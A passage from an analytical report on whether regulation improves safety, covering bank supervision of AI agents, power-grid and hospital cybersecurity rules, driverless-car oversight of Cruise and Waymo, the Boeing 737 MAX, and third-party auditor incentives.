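Access reviews also revealed that the lender had given the agents far broader permissions than their tasks required, because its system for granting access was designed only for employees with job descriptions. Broad permissions increase the damage that a faulty or compromised agent can do. Guda and colleagues recommend giving each agent access only to the tools it needs, and removing personal information from data before it reaches the AI model.

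According to this account, a complete record shows how the agents reached a decision, but the decision may still be wrong. The account covers a single lender, whose records are confidential, and gives no error rates or number of security breaches. It shows that audits can find faults in agents, but not how many faults the audits miss.

### Do examiners test models or read files?

Bank examiners seem mostly to review evidence that the bank has produced. Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, says banks are already used to "spreadsheet-driven examinations". Examiners go through a list of controls, ask who is responsible for each, request evidence that the bank has tested it and follow up on repairs. The firm expects them to do the same with AI, using an industry framework with 230 control objectives, and warns that written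 explanations won't be enough.

That is better than checking whether a policy exists, but the bank still chooses what to test and how. Examiners could instead run the credit model on 1,000 old loans they picked themselves. To test an AI agent, they could use made-up loan applications with known correct answers.

Such tests take time and skill. Systemic Risk Centre (2025) argues that examinations are too labour-intensive and rigid for a fast-changing industry. It proposes that software handle checklists and documentation requirements so that examiners can concentrate on higher risks. Automating the paperwork could make supervision more demanding if examiners used the time they saved to test models.

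Supervisors' recent questions about AI concern more than paperwork. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, report that American regulators have asked banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. European supervisors are pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from a serious disruption. The report doesn't specify whether regulators want banks to answer the question about control with a document or a demonstration.

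Supervisors can sometimes catch a bad model without testing it. The German study got its figures for predicted and actual defaults from the central bank, which collected both for every loan of at least €1.5 million as part of its supervisory work. German officials therefore already had the data to see that approved models were predicting too few defaults, though they needed several years of results to rule out bad luck.

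American regulators don't appear to publish anything similar for banks' AI. Banks compare their models' predictions with results, but they generally share the comparisons only with their examiners. If regulators released even anonymous totals, researchers could compare banks above and below the $30 billion line. Agents would be harder to include, because banks would first have to agree on what counts as an error when an agent completes a dozen steps and gets one wrong.

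## Power grids and hospital networks: does compliance bring security?

In the United States, power companies have had mandatory cybersecurity standards since 2008, and hospitals must protect patient data by law. Researchers have had longer to study these rules than any rule about today's AI. People who work with the grid standards agree that they gave power companies a basic level of protection. One study found fewer breaches by outsiders after hospitals attested to meeting federal requirements, but no further drop the next year. None of this research counted attacks on AI systems, so applying it to AI requires inference.

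### How the grid standards work

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) began as a voluntary industry body after a blackout in 1965. A 2005 law gave it the power to develop binding standards, subject to approval by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). It now has 14 Critical Infrastructure Protection (NERC CIP) standards, which cover matters such as staff training, network boundaries, software updates and suppliers. Regional bodies audit utilities, which can be fined for violations.

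A utility first ranks each of its computer systems as high, medium or low impact, depending on how badly the system's failure or takeover by an attacker would disrupt the grid. Nearly all the other duties depend on this ranking. The security vendor Dispel's examples are major control centres for high impact, large power stations and important substations for medium, and smaller substations and many renewable sites for low.

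*The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations* (Sahin, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 22 people who audit, follow, advise on or write the standards. It describes some very detailed duties. A utility must review the available security updates for its covered equipment every 35 days and keep proof of the review. It must also keep a "baseline", a record of how each device is set up, and test the security controls after a change. Passwords need at least eight characters of at least three types.

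FERC calls the standards "results-based" and notes that they don't specify a technology or method. But 19 of the 22 people interviewed described most of them as very prescriptive. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, the password requirement is a technique rule. The newer supplier standard is a management rule, because it requires a plan and leaves the details to the utility. Neither limits how many break-ins a utility may have. Lawfare's *Cybersecurity Regulation* argues that security rules are performance-based only if someone can measure the outcome, and these standards don't meet that test.

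### What the standards improved

All 22 people told Sahin and colleagues that the standards provide baseline security for the industry. They had worked with the standards for 15 years on average, which may bias them towards thinking the work is worthwhile. But many also harshly criticized particular requirements, which makes their agreement more convincing.

A 2019 study by Rebecca Slayton and Aaron Clark-Ginsberg had reached a similar view. According to Sahin and colleagues, it found that the standards reduced many cyber risks and left the grid better prepared. Clark-Ginsberg was more cautious in a talk on the grid standards, *Regulating Complex Critical Infrastructure Risks*, saying that regulations are imperfect but may improve how complex industries manage risk.

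In their other paper, *Beyond regulatory capture*, Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg argue that people who worry about an industry writing rules to suit itself overlook part of what happens when it helps write them. Regulators couldn't simply hire neutral experts in protecting a grid from cyberattack, because people develop that expertise partly by arguing over the rules. Sahin and colleagues add that the process helped computer specialists and the engineers who run physical equipment work together, though security demands still clash with keeping the power on.

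Macey, Welton and Wiseman (2024), in *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era*, are more worried about self-regulation. They think it was adequate when regulated monopolies ran nearly every part of the grid, but that the industry's interests no longer match the public's well enough. Their article is about reliable electricity supply in general, not cybersecurity, but one of Sahin and colleagues' interviewees had seen something similar on teams drafting security standards, where some members from small utilities came just to keep low-impact systems out of a standard.

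These studies are evidence about practices, as insiders describe them. They can't show how many attacks the standards stopped.

### Working for the auditor

Some utilities changed their equipment to avoid the rules. Under the first three versions of the standards, sites without a certain kind of outside network connection were exempt from most requirements. Alrich (2016), a consultant who writes about the standards, describes utilities that put off connecting their substations for this reason, and a few that removed existing connections. These utilities then had to send technicians to do work that staff could have done remotely.

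A substation without a connection is harder to attack remotely, so this was more than avoidance. The rule may have improved security at those sites by accident, while making it harder for the utility to see what was happening there.

Audits also take a lot of work. One consultant told Sahin and colleagues about a company that had spent some 2,000 hours gathering evidence, about a year's work for one person. Sixteen of the 22 participants said some utilities take people off their normal operations and maintenance work to prepare, and nine described mock audits in which staff rehearse their answers. Ten thought the security value didn't justify the effort.

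The standards allow no errors, which is part of the problem. Suppose a utility has 1,000 covered devices and checks each one for updates every 35 days. That is about 10,400 checks a year, so even if it gets 99.9% of them right, it still has about ten violations to report. Under the auditors' process, a missed update on a minor device counts about as much as one that could affect a power station. Ten people wanted auditors to judge a utility's security as a whole instead.

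These complaints come mostly from people with a stake in lighter audits, since 19 of the 22 had worked on implementing the standards. Even so, 17 considered fines essential and 12 thought the existing ones didn't deter enough. One said it "got the industry's attention" when Duke, a large power company, was fined about $10 million for claiming to do things it wasn't doing.

Detailed rules can also go out of date. Many security specialists now prefer long passphrases to short, complex passwords, but one former auditor pointed out that the standards don't allow a passphrase without the required mix of characters. Another participant said a new standard can take two to four years to come into force. A network monitoring standard ordered by FERC took only about a year to write, but a drafter feared that the people who wrote it hadn't understood what it would involve for utilities.

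### Do the grid standards reach AI?

The standards classify a system by the damage its loss could do, not by the kind of software it runs, so they should apply to an AI tool on a server in a high-impact control centre. If the tool recommended how much power each plant should produce, the utility would have to control who can log in to the server, keep it updated and record changes to it, but wouldn't have to show that the recommendations were good.

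However, much of the grid lies outside the strictest requirements. NERC set out to test its standards against new risks, including AI and cloud computing, according to Buchanan's slides for utilities, *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) Roadmap* (2026). NERC's resulting *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) found that most of the technology that operates the grid now falls outside the high and medium tiers, and that the share inside them is shrinking. Perhaps nearly all new power plants allow remote access, often by outside companies that aren't registered with NERC.

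The roadmap's main analysis mentions AI as one area where companies are adopting cloud systems to support the grid, along with data analysis and control systems for resources such as solar farms and batteries. It doesn't treat AI models as needing their own security controls. The roadmap's main proposals are a mandatory second proof of identity at login, better protection for data that crosses public networks, and faster work on rules for cloud services.

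The current standards are poorly suited to cloud services. Auditors expect evidence about each device, but a cloud provider can move a customer's work between thousands of machines. A consultant's post on Energy Central gives this as the reason utilities hardly use the cloud for grid operations. If the supplier of the control-centre tool offers it only as a cloud service, the utility may have to choose between this better tool and an older one it can audit.

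NERC is considering a separate set of standards for this problem. The "100-series" would run in parallel with the existing rules and give utilities more flexibility, according to *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis. Past experience suggests the process could be slow. Companies in other industries have used virtualization, which lets one physical computer act as several, for decades, but FERC didn't approve 11 standards revised to suit it until March 2026, in *Order No. 919; Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026).

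NERC's encryption standard covers links between control centres but not links from power plants to control centres. *Securing Grid Communications Infrastructure*, a brief in the Department of Energy's research archive, warns about communications outside the protected sites. An AI tool on a well-protected server could still give bad advice if someone altered the readings sent to it. FERC's other March order strengthens the rules for low-impact sites, but NERC says the revised standard suggests a second proof of identity without requiring it.

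### Hospitals with the same tools and different results

The hospital research has the advantage of counting breaches. In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) followed American hospitals from 2005 to 2013, starting with 3,998 and ending with 5,882. They recorded which of ten security tools each hospital had, including firewalls, encryption and fingerprint scanners, and matched the hospitals to 938 publicly known data breaches.

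The researchers wanted to know whether security tools work less well in hospitals that adopt technology for show, which they call symbolic adoption, than in hospitals that make it part of their daily work. They couldn't directly observe which hospitals were doing which, so they used a statistical model that sorted hospitals into two groups by how their chance of a breach changed over time. One group's risk levelled off after 2006, while the other's kept rising. By 2013, the estimated gap between the groups was 38 percentage points.

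Angst and colleagues called the second group symbolic because its hospitals tended to have the traits the researchers expected in hospitals that adopt technology for show. For example, they were smaller, older and more often run for profit. Six of the seven predicted traits matched, the exception being that teaching hospitals mostly fell into the other group.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The breaches determined which group a hospital was in, so it isn't surprising that one group had more of them, and the difference doesn't show that taking security less seriously causes breaches. Small hospitals may also have had more breaches because they were short of money, however seriously they took security.

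The symbolic group must also have been small. Only 121 of the 5,882 hospitals (2.1%) had a breach in 2013. If hospitals in the symbolic group had at least a 38% chance of a breach, the group can have included at most about one hospital in 20. So even if "symbolic" is the right label, the study isn't evidence that most hospitals were complying for show.

Its most surprising result is that hospitals with more tools had more breaches. The published coefficients imply roughly these changes in the odds of a breach for each extra tool:

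| | 2005 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| All hospitals | 40% higher | 65% higher |
| "Substantive" group | 46% higher | 72% higher |
| "Symbolic" group | 11% lower | 43% higher |

The 11% fall could easily be due to chance. Angst and colleagues conclude that symbolic adoption makes tools less effective, because the link between tools and breaches clearly worsened over time only in the symbolic group. But the difference between the two groups' trends could also be due to chance, and in 2013 an extra tool still went with a larger increase in breaches in the substantive group than in the symbolic one.

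The link between security tools and breaches probably doesn't mean that the tools cause break-ins. Angst and colleagues suggest that hospitals that advertise their security may attract hackers, or that buying more tools shows that a hospital has valuable data. They also checked whether hospitals were buying tools after a breach, and the results hardly changed. Hospital size could also explain the link, because large hospitals have more staff, more records and usually more tools. The researchers used size to predict which group a hospital belonged to, but they didn't adjust the link between tools and breaches for it.

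The way Angst and colleagues counted breaches could have strengthened that link. If a hospital group had a breach, they counted every hospital in it as breached, because most groups share a patient index. An earlier study that used the same databases without this rule found 234 breached hospitals between 2005 and 2010, while Angst and colleagues found 515.

The same federal data-protection law covered all these hospitals, so the study can help show whether security tools work, but not whether hospitals would have been less secure without the law.

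### What happened after hospitals attested

*Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) comes closer to testing a requirement. The federal government was paying hospitals and doctors to adopt electronic records, and they had to attest that they were making "meaningful use" of them, which included a security requirement. According to *Protect Electronic Health Information*, a guide for clinicians from the records company SOAPware, the form required only a "yes" to having analysed the security risks and corrected the weaknesses found.

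Kwon and Johnson matched hospitals that had attested to the first stage of the programme with hospitals that had seemed about equally likely to attest but hadn't. They then compared how the number of breaches changed in each group. The results depended on the kind of breach:

| Kind of breach | Soon after attesting | Later |
|---|---|---|
| By outsiders | Fewer | No further improvement the next year |
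| Accidental, by staff | More | Fewer |
| Deliberate, by staff | No link | No link |

These numbers should not have changed if attesting were only a formality, so the study is some evidence that better security can follow a requirement that is easy to meet on paper. But hospitals chose whether to attest, and those that did may have been about to improve anyway. They were also installing or extending record systems at the time. The early rise in accidents could have come from that work, or from staff becoming better at noticing accidents. The comparison can't separate the effect of the security requirement from that of the rest of the programme.

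Kwon and Johnson's earlier study, *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (2013), is less encouraging. It used data from 243 hospitals and found that compliance had no effect on actual security where security operations were well developed. Those hospitals may already have been doing more than the rules required, so a minimum standard could still help weaker ones.

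### Why breach counts mislead

In 2025 NERC received just one report of a qualifying cybersecurity incident, according to RTO Insider (2026), a trade publication. That could mean that the grid is very secure or that utilities report very little. Everyone Sahin and colleagues interviewed said it was unclear which incidents count. One said that utilities see hundreds or thousands of attempts a day, so they could report "a bunch of noises" or nothing. Eight said utilities hesitate to report incidents because they don't trust what the authorities will do with the information.

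Hospitals have the opposite problem. Angst and colleagues cite 2015 figures in which healthcare had more breaches than any other industry, and an estimate that a stolen medical record sold for $50, compared with $1 for a stolen social security number. Thieves therefore had a good reason to target hospitals, and anyone who compared industries by breaches alone might have blamed regulation for breaches that happened because medical records sold for more.

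Attackers can also distort a careful comparison by changing targets. Suppose there are two groups of 100 hospitals, each group has ten break-ins a year, and a new rule makes the first group harder to attack. If attackers turn to the second group, the first might have six break-ins and the second 14. Kwon and Johnson's method would credit the rule with preventing eight break-ins, because the first group had four fewer and the second had four more, even though the total is still 20.

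### What carries over to AI security

AI runs on ordinary computers, so the basic protections apply almost unchanged. Requiring a second proof of identity at login helps protect the server behind the hospital's deterioration model, as it does a payroll server. NERC's roadmap calls this one of the most effective defences, and also stresses that companies need to know what equipment they have and how it communicates. Similarly, a hospital can't protect its AI models if it doesn't know which ones it runs. Logs and narrow permissions matter even more for AI agents, as the lender whose agents had too many permissions found.

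The grid's routine checks are a worse fit. A 35-day cycle is reasonable for a device that rarely changes, but if a supplier updates an AI model every week, a hospital that tests it every 35 days will test only one version in five. Security chiefs in the industry survey described earlier had the same concern about annual assessments.

The grid's baseline rule requires testing after each change, which suits AI better. A hospital could run a fixed set of security tests on each new version, provided the supplier told it about the release. But the baseline standard is already among those that utilities violate most often, because tracking every change is so much work. Sahin and colleagues recommend automating evidence collection, which would probably be essential for a model that changes weekly.

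Another difficulty is that an AI agent can do harm without breaking any access rule. A manipulated agent may still log in with valid credentials and use only the tools it has permission to use. Checking who logged in won't reveal the problem, so a person or other software has to check whether the action made sense. NERC notes that network monitoring works badly when a company doesn't know what normal traffic looks like, and normal behaviour is harder to define for an agent that handles each task differently.

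Repairs to AI models are also harder to verify. An auditor can confirm that a utility installed a software update, but retraining a model may make a weakness rarer without removing it, so "corrected" on a form could mean anything from a complete repair to a slight improvement.

Rule-makers must also decide how much detail to give. Seven of the people Sahin and colleagues interviewed said small utilities need step-by-step instructions because they don't have the staff to devise their own, while large ones prefer to be left alone. Sahin and colleagues propose requiring an outcome and offering a detailed but optional way to reach it. That would probably suit hospitals too, since independent hospitals test their models least. The optional steps would need frequent revision, or they could become outdated as the password rule did.

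The grid and hospital studies contain no figures on whether attackers succeed less often against AI in regulated industries. Even successful attacks would be hard to count. If tampering makes the deterioration model suddenly start missing patients, the hospital may record a malfunction and never discover the cause.

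## Driverless cars and aircraft: do reporting duties and stop orders work?

Transport offers better evidence about AI in real use than the other industries do. Unlike attacks on AI systems, which often leave no trace, car crashes usually leave visible damage and often lead to a police report. At least one driverless-car company also publishes how far its cars drive, and regulators can order cars off the road. These orders clearly change what companies do, and the largest operator, Waymo, has far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. But no published study appears to show that regulation caused Waymo's lower crash rate.

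### Getting permission in California

The US government does not approve driverless cars before they go on the road. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and states decide who may operate them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires more than most. Under its rules, set out in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it applies to run a commercial service. It must drive 50,000 miles at each testing stage and write a "safety case", a structured argument that its vehicles, software and operations are safe.

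Fifty thousand miles is too few to show much about injuries. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. A driverless car with the same rate would have an 83% chance of finishing a 50,000-mile stage without an injury crash, and a car with three times that rate would still have a 57% chance. The test miles can reveal frequent faults, but the DMV has to rely mostly on the safety case, which the company writes.

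The 2026 rules give officials more information and more enforcement options after a company gets its permit. Police can send a company a notice when its car breaks a traffic law, companies must report their mileage, and the DMV can limit where, how fast and in what weather a fleet drives without cancelling the permit.

### The federal crash reports

NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, has required crash reports since 2021. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires a company to report crashes on public roads if its driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. The company must report within five days if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist, or a vehicle needed towing. Less serious crashes go into monthly reports. A company that fails to report fully and truthfully can be fined up to $27,874 per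 violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million.

The 2025 amendment gave companies more time to report crashes and reduced what they have to report. They can now leave out many crashes that cause $1,000 of damage or less, unless the driverless car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. It also narrowed the duty for driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake but need an attentive driver. If a car using one of these systems hits a wall and needs towing, but no airbag opens and nobody goes to hospital, its maker no longer has to report the crash. *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a briefing by the law firm Sidley, concludes that the order kept its basic structure but became significantly easier to comply with.

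Researchers probably lose little useful information when companies stop reporting minor crashes. A California State Assembly paper cites 927 crashes that driverless-car companies reported to NHTSA in 12 months, but many of these may have been minor. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the descriptions of 736 earlier crashes and judged that a reasonable person would have reported at most 22% of them to the police. However, because the reporting rules changed, a fall in reports after June 2025 isn't evidence of safer cars.

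Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep their crash descriptions confidential. Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all the descriptions had some text blacked out, and a few were blacked out completely.

A larger gap is that the order covers only crashes. If a car drives into a construction site and the workers jump out of the way, the company doesn't have to report it under this order. NHTSA can still investigate, but someone else has to tell the agency first.

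### Recalling software

A company that finds a safety defect must recall the affected vehicles. For driving software, the recall is usually an update that the company sends to its cars. Ordinary recalls often fail because owners never take their cars to a garage, but Waymo runs its own fleet and can update every car.

An installed software update may not fix the problem. Late last year Waymo updated its software to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA began examining in November 2026 whether the update had failed, and that most of the violations came after the update.

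That may be less bad than it sounds. Suppose Waymo's cars illegally passed ten school buses in 10 million miles before the update and 20 in 40 million miles afterwards. Two-thirds of the violations would have come after the update, even though the rate had halved. NHTSA would need the mileage, and preferably the number of school buses the cars met, to tell whether the update helped.

### Cruise in 2023

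Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. In August 2023 a state commission allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides at any hour. About a week later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed.

On the night of October 2, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street and threw her in front of a Cruise car. The car braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car began pulling over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

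Cruise staff met regulators the next day and played a video of the crash. They didn't mention the dragging, and a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing it in the video. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that more than 100 employees had known about it before those meetings. The firm blamed poor leadership and hostility toward regulators, but didn't find that staff had intended to deceive them.

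The DMV said it learned about the dragging from another agency. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later and recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a crash. Its chief executive resigned in November. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

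Cruise paid about $2.1 million in fines: $112,500 to the state commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 in a criminal case over a false report. That was small compared with the more than $10 billion GM had put into the company. Losing permission to operate, and the trust of officials who could restore it, was a far bigger threat than the penalties for bad reporting.

This case partly supports both the view that regulation works and the view that it produces paperwork. Cruise filed the required report on time but left out the most important fact. However, officials got the full video within two weeks and could act on it. Other companies had good reason to be more candid afterwards, though nobody has measured whether they were.

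### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo opened freeway trips to the public in November 2025. It paused them in May 2026 because its cars had entered stretches closed for construction, and began resuming them on July 29, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* attributes the first pause to 13 incidents and reports that Waymo recalled about 4,000 vehicles over them.

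The same failure then happened again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites recall documents that list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) describes two episodes that drew the DMV's attention. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and video of it spread on social media.

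On November 11, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard", even though Waymo had already taken corrective action (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, but it also stopped freeway trips everywhere else. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). City streets were unaffected.

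Waymo filed two recalls on November 19, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and for now the only remedy is to keep the vehicles off freeways. The other followed a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. Waymo had finished the update for that recall on November 6, 13 days before filing it.

California's order came six days after the first of the two episodes, compared with 22 days in the Cruise case. It dealt with a hazard before anyone was hurt, which a system based on crash reports alone could not have done. For as long as it lasts, the ban removes the risk of Waymo's cars driving into freeway construction sites in California.

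It is less clear whether the order made the roads safer overall. Some passengers will now take a human-driven car on the freeway instead, and human drivers also hit construction workers. Nobody outside Waymo seems to know how many freeway miles its cars drove between incidents, or how often human drivers enter closed lanes. The order also doesn't repair the software. Waymo must show the DMV that its corrections work before the ban ends. The quality of that check will matter more than the length of the ban, because Waymo evidently thought it had solved the problem after the first pause.

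### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo published its own analysis of 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver through June 2026. The company found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

Waymo counts its crashes from the reports it must send to NHTSA. For human drivers, it uses police records and official mileage estimates from the same areas, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense areas. It also raises the human figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. The result is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.67 for Waymo.

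Without the last adjustment, the human figure would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%, so the adjustment affects the size of the result but not its direction. Crashes in which an airbag opened also fell by 82%, with no such adjustment.

The choice of neighbourhoods makes a bigger difference. Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues used police reports from the whole urban area, without either adjustment, and got 1.27. Waymo's cars had 0.67, which is 90% below Waymo's benchmark and about half the lower one.

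Teoh and colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, so their study is a useful outside check. They compared about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same areas. Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Some of the difference in injury crashes arises because the Waymo car had nobody inside to injure in 31 of the 64 crashes they counted.

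This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are more reliable than the average human driver on city streets. It does not cover freeways, where California intervened. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so Waymo's advantage over a careful, sober driver would be smaller.

The analysis compares software with human drivers, rather than regulated with unregulated software, so it isn't evidence that regulation made the cars safe. Waymo's years of work on its technology and its commercial reasons to avoid injuring anyone could also explain their safety. However, regulation did make the analysis possible, since the crash counts come from mandatory reports.

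### Comparing states and companies

Waymo operates in California and in three states that have generally asked for much less before a company starts. Combining its figures by city gives a rough comparison:

| | California | Arizona, Texas and Georgia |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 149.5 million | 121.8 million |
| Waymo injury crashes per million miles | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Human injury crashes per million miles | 4.8 | 2.5 |
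| Difference | 84% lower | 77% lower |

California looks worse if we compare Waymo's crash rates and better if we compare Waymo's advantage over human drivers. Neither comparison is strong evidence about regulation, because that advantage differed much more between two cities under the same California DMV (90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles) than between the two groups of states.

The main obstacle is that Waymo uses broadly the same driving system everywhere, so a fix that California forces also reaches Phoenix, just as hospitals can share a developer's fix. Potter points out in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the November pause reached every market where Waymo drove on freeways, although the order covered only one state. Permissive states can also intervene, as Arizona did in 2018 when it suspended Uber's tests after one of the company's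 cars killed a pedestrian.

Crash rates for Cruise and Waymo can't be compared, even though both had permits from the same regulator in the same city. NHTSA doesn't make companies report their mileage, and only Waymo published enough to calculate a rate, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). By count, Waymo accounted for 488 of the 736 crashes that Teoh and colleagues examined, and Cruise for 141. Counting only driverless crashes that people might have reported to the police, Waymo had 64 and Cruise had 41.

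As a crude estimate, Cruise's rate of such crashes was around six times Waymo's, if Cruise's claim of about 5 million driverless miles by autumn 2023 is right. At Waymo's rate, Cruise would have needed about 32 million miles to have 41 such crashes. Part of the difference is due to Cruise driving mostly in San Francisco, where traffic is harder.

The same permit system had approved both companies, so it apparently didn't separate the better one from the worse one. The suspension did remove the company with the higher estimated rate. Waymo's figures can't reflect this possible benefit of regulation, because they leave out companies that are no longer on the road.

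California's new mileage rule should make such comparisons easier there. Teoh and colleagues want a similar national rule, with miles reported by month, place and whether a human was supervising.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Airliners face far stricter review before use than driverless cars do. A manufacturer can't sell an airliner in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design, which takes years. The FAA can also ground an aircraft at any time. If strict regulation were enough to make automated systems safe, it should have worked in aviation.

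Yet two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, though the aircraft had two.

Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled. Boeing wanted the MAX to fly so much like older 737s that pilots wouldn't need expensive simulator training. It had promised one airline a discount of about $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots did need that training.

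Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the 737 MAX. American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's staff to check designs on the agency's behalf, partly because it doesn't have enough specialists. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that by late 2016 the FAA had handed over 79 of the plane's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

The FAA also had an outdated understanding of MCAS. Boeing first described it as a system that would make small adjustments in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. Some FAA test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training told the inspector general that they hadn't known about it. The FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

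Boeing had assumed that pilots would react to a false activation within a few seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Investigators for a House of Representatives committee found that some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, but found no evidence that they had told the agency.

A lack of information is an even weaker explanation for what the FAA did between the crashes. After the first, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The agency reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, when China and the European Union had already done so.

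The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from both sensors, activate only once per event and never overpower a pilot pulling back on the controls. The FAA required simulator training. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The law also gave the FAA a say in which company employees could act on its behalf, and limited how much the agency could delegate to companies for new and critical features.

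These changes didn't fix everything at Boeing. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers hadn't put its bolts back, which was a manufacturing fault rather than a software one. The MAX's failures show that a regulator with strong powers can miss a fatal flaw if the company controls most of the information, and can fail to act even after it learns about the danger. But one aircraft's failures don't make certification useless, since the FAA had overseen decades of very safe flying.

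### What carries over to AI

MCAS followed fixed rules written by engineers and was not AI. It responded to a false sensor reading as they had designed it to. Once investigators understood the fault, Boeing could change the rules and test whether one bad sensor could still make MCAS push the nose down. Engineers can be less confident that they have fixed a driving system that learns from data, because software that learns to recognise one layout of cones may still miss another. Waymo's closed-lane incidents after its first recall fit that pattern, although the public reports don't explain their technical cause.

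Driverless-car software also changes faster than aircraft software. A driverless-car company may release several versions in a year, whereas the MAX took about five years to certify, and Boeing could not freely change its flight-control software afterwards.

Driverless car regulators rely on companies for safety information almost as much as aircraft regulators do. Boeing didn't make clear to everyone at the FAA how much MCAS had changed, and Cruise didn't tell regulators that its car had dragged someone. In both cases officials had the power to stop the product but lacked the information that would have given them a reason to use it. California's permits have a similar weakness, because the DMV's staff need to know enough about driving software to notice what a company has left out of its safety case.

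## What this implies for rules written for AI

Regulators who depend on a company for safety information, as Boeing's and Cruise's did, can require an outside audit. But the company usually chooses and pays the auditor, as employers do under New York's hiring law, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose a client. A randomised experiment with Indian factories suggests that changing this arrangement can lead auditors to report far more honestly.

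The evidence for most other design choices is indirect. Lawmakers will have to make some of them on weak evidence, and should write the rules so that researchers can find out whether they worked.

### Who pays the auditor

Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly audit. Auditors visit three times a year, measure pollution and send a report to the factory and the regulator. The system had several safeguards on paper, including recertification of auditors every two years and the regulator's power to ban those who filed false reports. But factories paid about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper one cost roughly $800 at a typical textile factory, so some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

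Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One kept the usual system, and the other had four changes over two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
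- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

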